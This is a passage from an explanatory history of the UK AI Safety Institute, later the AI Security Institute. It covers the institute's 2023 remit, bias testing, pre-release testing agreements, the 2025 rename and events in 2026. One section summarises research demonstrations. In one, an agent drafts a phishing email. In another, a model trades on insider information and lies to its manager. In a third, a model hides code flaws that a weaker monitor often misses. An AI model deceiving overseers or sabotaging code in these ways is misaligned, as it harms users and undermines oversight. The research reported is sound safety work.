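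In its plans for research, DSIT suggested tools for analysing training data for bias and a study of why testers sometimes underestimate what a model can do. For the third function, DSIT noted that competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies can tell each other, and suggested that the institute might act as a trusted go-between. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. DSIT offered these as examples and did not commit to any of them.

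### The same systems as the summit, but more harms

DSIT wrote that the institute's scope "matches" that of the summit. The two did match in the systems they covered, which were highly capable general-purpose models and any narrow systems with high potential for harm. A simple program that sorts job applications would probably have been outside the remit.

The institute's remit covered a much wider range of harms than the Bletchley summit's agenda. DSIT defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including social and psychological harms and harms to individuals. Ministers had used a similar definition for the summit, but had chosen to discuss only misuse and loss of control. For the institute, DSIT listed discrimination as something to test for, which would include a frontier model giving poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice.

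In September, ministers had cited the risk of duplicating other forums' work as a reason to leave bias out, but in November DSIT planned to build on the work of others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. DSIT accepted that some social effects appear only once people are using a system, so it planned to do some of these evaluations after release, using data on usage and reports of incidents. This partly answered the objection that testing a model in isolation misses its effects on the people who use it.

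The founding paper gave Britain's institute a clearer instruction to test models for discrimination than its US counterpart had received. The White House had asked the US institute for guidance on discrimination, to help regulators.

### No power over releases

DSIT limited the institute's authority. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or take responsibility for releases, and its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests.

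This was partly scientific caution. DSIT warned that evaluations might not reveal all of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked. A government certificate based on such tests could have given people false confidence, and companies could have used it in their advertising.

On the day of the launch, Donelan (2023) sent the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, which gave an additional reason for the state to run national security tests. She wrote that the tests could have legal consequences for private organisations, as well as requiring very sensitive knowledge. The letter repeats the founding paper's limits and does not suggest that the institute would gain legal powers later.

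### The taskforce's other jobs, and the money

The institute took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, along with its research team, its chair Ian Hogarth and its advisory board. The taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capability, stayed in DSIT as policy work. Markson (2023) reported this division to civil servants the next day in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

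This separated the two purposes that ministers had given the taskforce since April. The separation probably made the institute more credible as a tester, because a team whose job includes promoting AI has some reason to play down the technology's faults. DSIT still hoped that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it.

The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". DSIT did not state the annual figure. The taskforce's £100 million was an initial investment, so the promise does not imply £100 million a year. The condition gave ministers an easy way to cut the budget. The commitment was still much longer than any the US institute had, since that institute began with no appropriation.

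### "Frontier" and "advanced"

Three days before the launch, the Frontier AI Taskforce described the planned institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on "frontier AI safety". In the founding paper, DSIT used almost the same sentence but wrote "advanced AI safety". The change does not necessarily mean that the government had widened the remit in between.

There is little evidence that using "advanced" instead of "frontier" brought more systems within the institute's remit. DSIT defined "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" together, called both terms contested, and used both to mean the cutting edge of AI. On the day of the launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* still referred to "new types of frontier AI". "Advanced" may have been easier to use after two months of complaints about "frontier".

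### Did Harris or other critics cause the widening?

Harris asked for a broad definition of AI safety on 1 November, and Britain published a broad remit on 2 November. It would be easy to conclude that she had changed the government's mind, but the earlier documents make that unlikely:

| Date in 2023 | Source | Harms to society or individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Sunak, announcing the institute | Bias and misinformation |
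| 30 October | Frontier AI Taskforce, second progress report | "Societal harm", one of four subjects for demonstrations at the summit |
| 1 November | Harris, London speech | Discrimination, wrongful imprisonment, deepfake abuse, disinformation |
| 2 November | DSIT, founding paper | Privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, psychological harm, damage to democracy |

Sunak had put bias in the remit six days before Harris spoke, so her speech cannot have been the reason for it. The open letter from more than 100 organisations and campaigners on 30 October and the letter from Democratic lawmakers the next day also came too late to have been the reason. The Royal Academy of Engineering called for action on the "real short-term risks that AI already poses", but it was replying to Sunak's speech.

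The dates do allow for earlier influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to a narrow idea of safety on 7 September, and American officials may have made Harris's argument in private well before she made it in public. According to one British official, the Americans had told Britain about the US institute months in advance, but that does not show that they asked Britain to add bias to its own institute's mandate.

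The full list of societal harms is harder to date. DSIT published it a day after Harris's speech, so officials could in theory have added privacy or discrimination overnight, and the surviving web version is one that DSIT updated in January 2024. Part of the text already existed by 30 October, when the mission appeared in almost identical words. Donelan's letter of 2 November has the same mission and the same reference to checking training data for bias, so at least those parts date from the launch.

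The AI Safety Institute's broad remit probably came mainly from work that British officials were already doing, although outside criticism may have encouraged that work. The taskforce had been recruiting people to work on social evaluations since September, and the government's discussion paper of 25 October covered societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. In February 2024 the institute wrote that its testing agenda had developed from those three areas.

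### The safety-testing agreement

The institute needed access to models before release. On the afternoon of 2 November, Sunak brought together ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies to discuss that access. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, was not among the countries.

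*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair, records the outcome. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They thought models should be tested both before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testing, depending on their circumstances, and to share results with other countries when it was safe.

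No company promises in the statement to hand over a particular model, and the statement sets no deadline or penalty. It also describes governments as having a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so this wording gave Britain little basis for insisting that their models be tested.

British ministers described the result in stronger terms than the text itself, in which the participants recognised the importance of collaborating. Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The government wrote in its overall statement on the summit that the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of models before release.

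Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and one of the participants, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The agreement did lead to tests. By February 2024, Hogarth's team had begun testing companies' models before release, as he reported in *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The British team had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a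 handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Three months later the arrangement looked less secure. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with the prime minister in the House of Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The institute had no power to make Anthropic share the model. The voluntary system has given the institute far more access than sceptics had reason to expect in 2023, but that access still depends on each company's willingness to keep providing it.

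### How much of the early work was about society?

In February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Hogarth announced two new research directors. Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, was known for his work on controlling systems more capable than people. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had presented in October as an expert on social harms, would not stay, although Hogarth hoped to collaborate with her in other ways.

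The institute had four subjects for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. For misuse, it had narrowed its work to hacking and to chemical and biological dangers, which it thought could do harm on the largest scale. It described societal impacts as how interacting with AI affected people and what kinds of task they used it for.

The AI Safety Institute also published three case studies that month, drawing on work it had done or commissioned for Bletchley. In the first, on misuse, experts from the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks and judged how well language models could perform each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But they did not compare novices with and without a model, so the study could not measure how much the models helped.

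The second case study was entirely about bias. Researchers repeated an earlier experiment on image generators with newer models, taking the first 12 pictures from each. Picture quality had improved but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who were not white. The researchers also designed the career-advice test, in which a language model played a teenager's friend. They chose careers because bad advice could cost someone money later in life, whereas many earlier tests of bias involved no such practical consequence.

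The third was about autonomous systems, and its three demonstrations were by outside partners:

- METR, formerly ARC Evals, told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not complete the steps for setting up an account to send it from.
- Apollo Research gave a model the job of managing an imaginary company's shares, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it.
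- Redwood Research had one model hide weaknesses in computer code and a less capable model look for them. The second model missed them about half the time.

By this measure, societal harm had a fair share of the early work. It was one of four testing subjects and one of three case studies, and it had its own research director. The institute did not say how it divided its staff or budget among subjects, so the true share could have been smaller.

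Bias and other societal impacts became less visible in the institute's work over the following year. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first test results, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not societal impacts. By October its researchers were describing societal impacts mainly in terms of psychological risk, such as whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe, and did not mention bias (AI Security Institute).

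This change of direction had begun early. In the February case study, the researchers said they would build on their work on bias by concentrating on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. Looking back on its first year, the AI Safety Institute still included effects on society among the subjects it tested. By early 2025 it listed its evaluation subjects as cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous abilities and safeguards, and mentioned "societal resilience" separately as an area of research. Bias had therefore almost disappeared from the institute's account of its work before any minister removed it.

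### February 2025: from safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle belonged to the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's Conservatives. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

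Kyle added that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". DSIT would deal with those through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that a system is trustworthy). Unlike ministers before Bletchley, Kyle named a programme for the work he was excluding, but he did not say that either programme could examine a frontier model before its release. The institute could, and in November 2023 DSIT had told it to look for bias in those examinations.

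Excluding freedom of speech was strange, because it had never been one of the institute's subjects for testing. Ministers may have been thinking of disinformation, or of American complaints that AI safety was a cover for censorship.

In the founding paper, DSIT had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping thieves from stealing a model. In the new name, "security" referred mainly to protecting the country and its citizens from people who use AI to do harm. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. Kyle warned Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

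The government gave conflicting accounts of how much was changing. Kyle told the House of Commons that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (Hansard's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025)). Ten days earlier, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* had said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", even as his department dropped its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newspaper he was "deeply concerned".

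Kyle's version is wrong about the founding paper, where bias and discrimination are explicit subjects for evaluation, and about the institute's first months, when its researchers designed a new test for bias. It is more accurate about the work of late 2024. Interest in the subject had declined gradually, and the renaming made that decline official policy, so a research director who wanted to return to the subject could no longer cite the founding paper for support.

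### The institute in 2026

The AI Security Institute's mission no longer mentions surprise. It is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing them. That would be broad enough to include bias. Ministers excluded bias in their statements, so a future minister could reverse the decision without rewriting the mission or asking Parliament to change a law.

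The institute has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. In September 2026 Jade Leung became its vice-chair and a security adviser to a new government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Its best-known recent work is on hacking. In April 2026 its tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Later in the year, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about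 as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The narrower gap matters because the institute relies on companies' cooperation, and no company can withdraw a dangerous open model once people have copies.

The institute has kept some of its work on societal impacts. It published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject that DSIT had listed in 2023 under both misuse and societal impacts. This work may have outlasted the work on discrimination because the institute can study manipulation as a security threat.

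Sunak's successors have kept his promise of funding. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money alone exceeds the taskforce's original budget. It was part of a wider package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which also aimed to help British AI companies grow.

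As the institute has gained money and influence, politicians have watched it more closely. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Sunak had argued in 2023 that governments needed to understand the technology before they wrote laws for it, but that argument for waiting is weaker after three years of government testing.

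On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as prime minister, and the government published it the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027.
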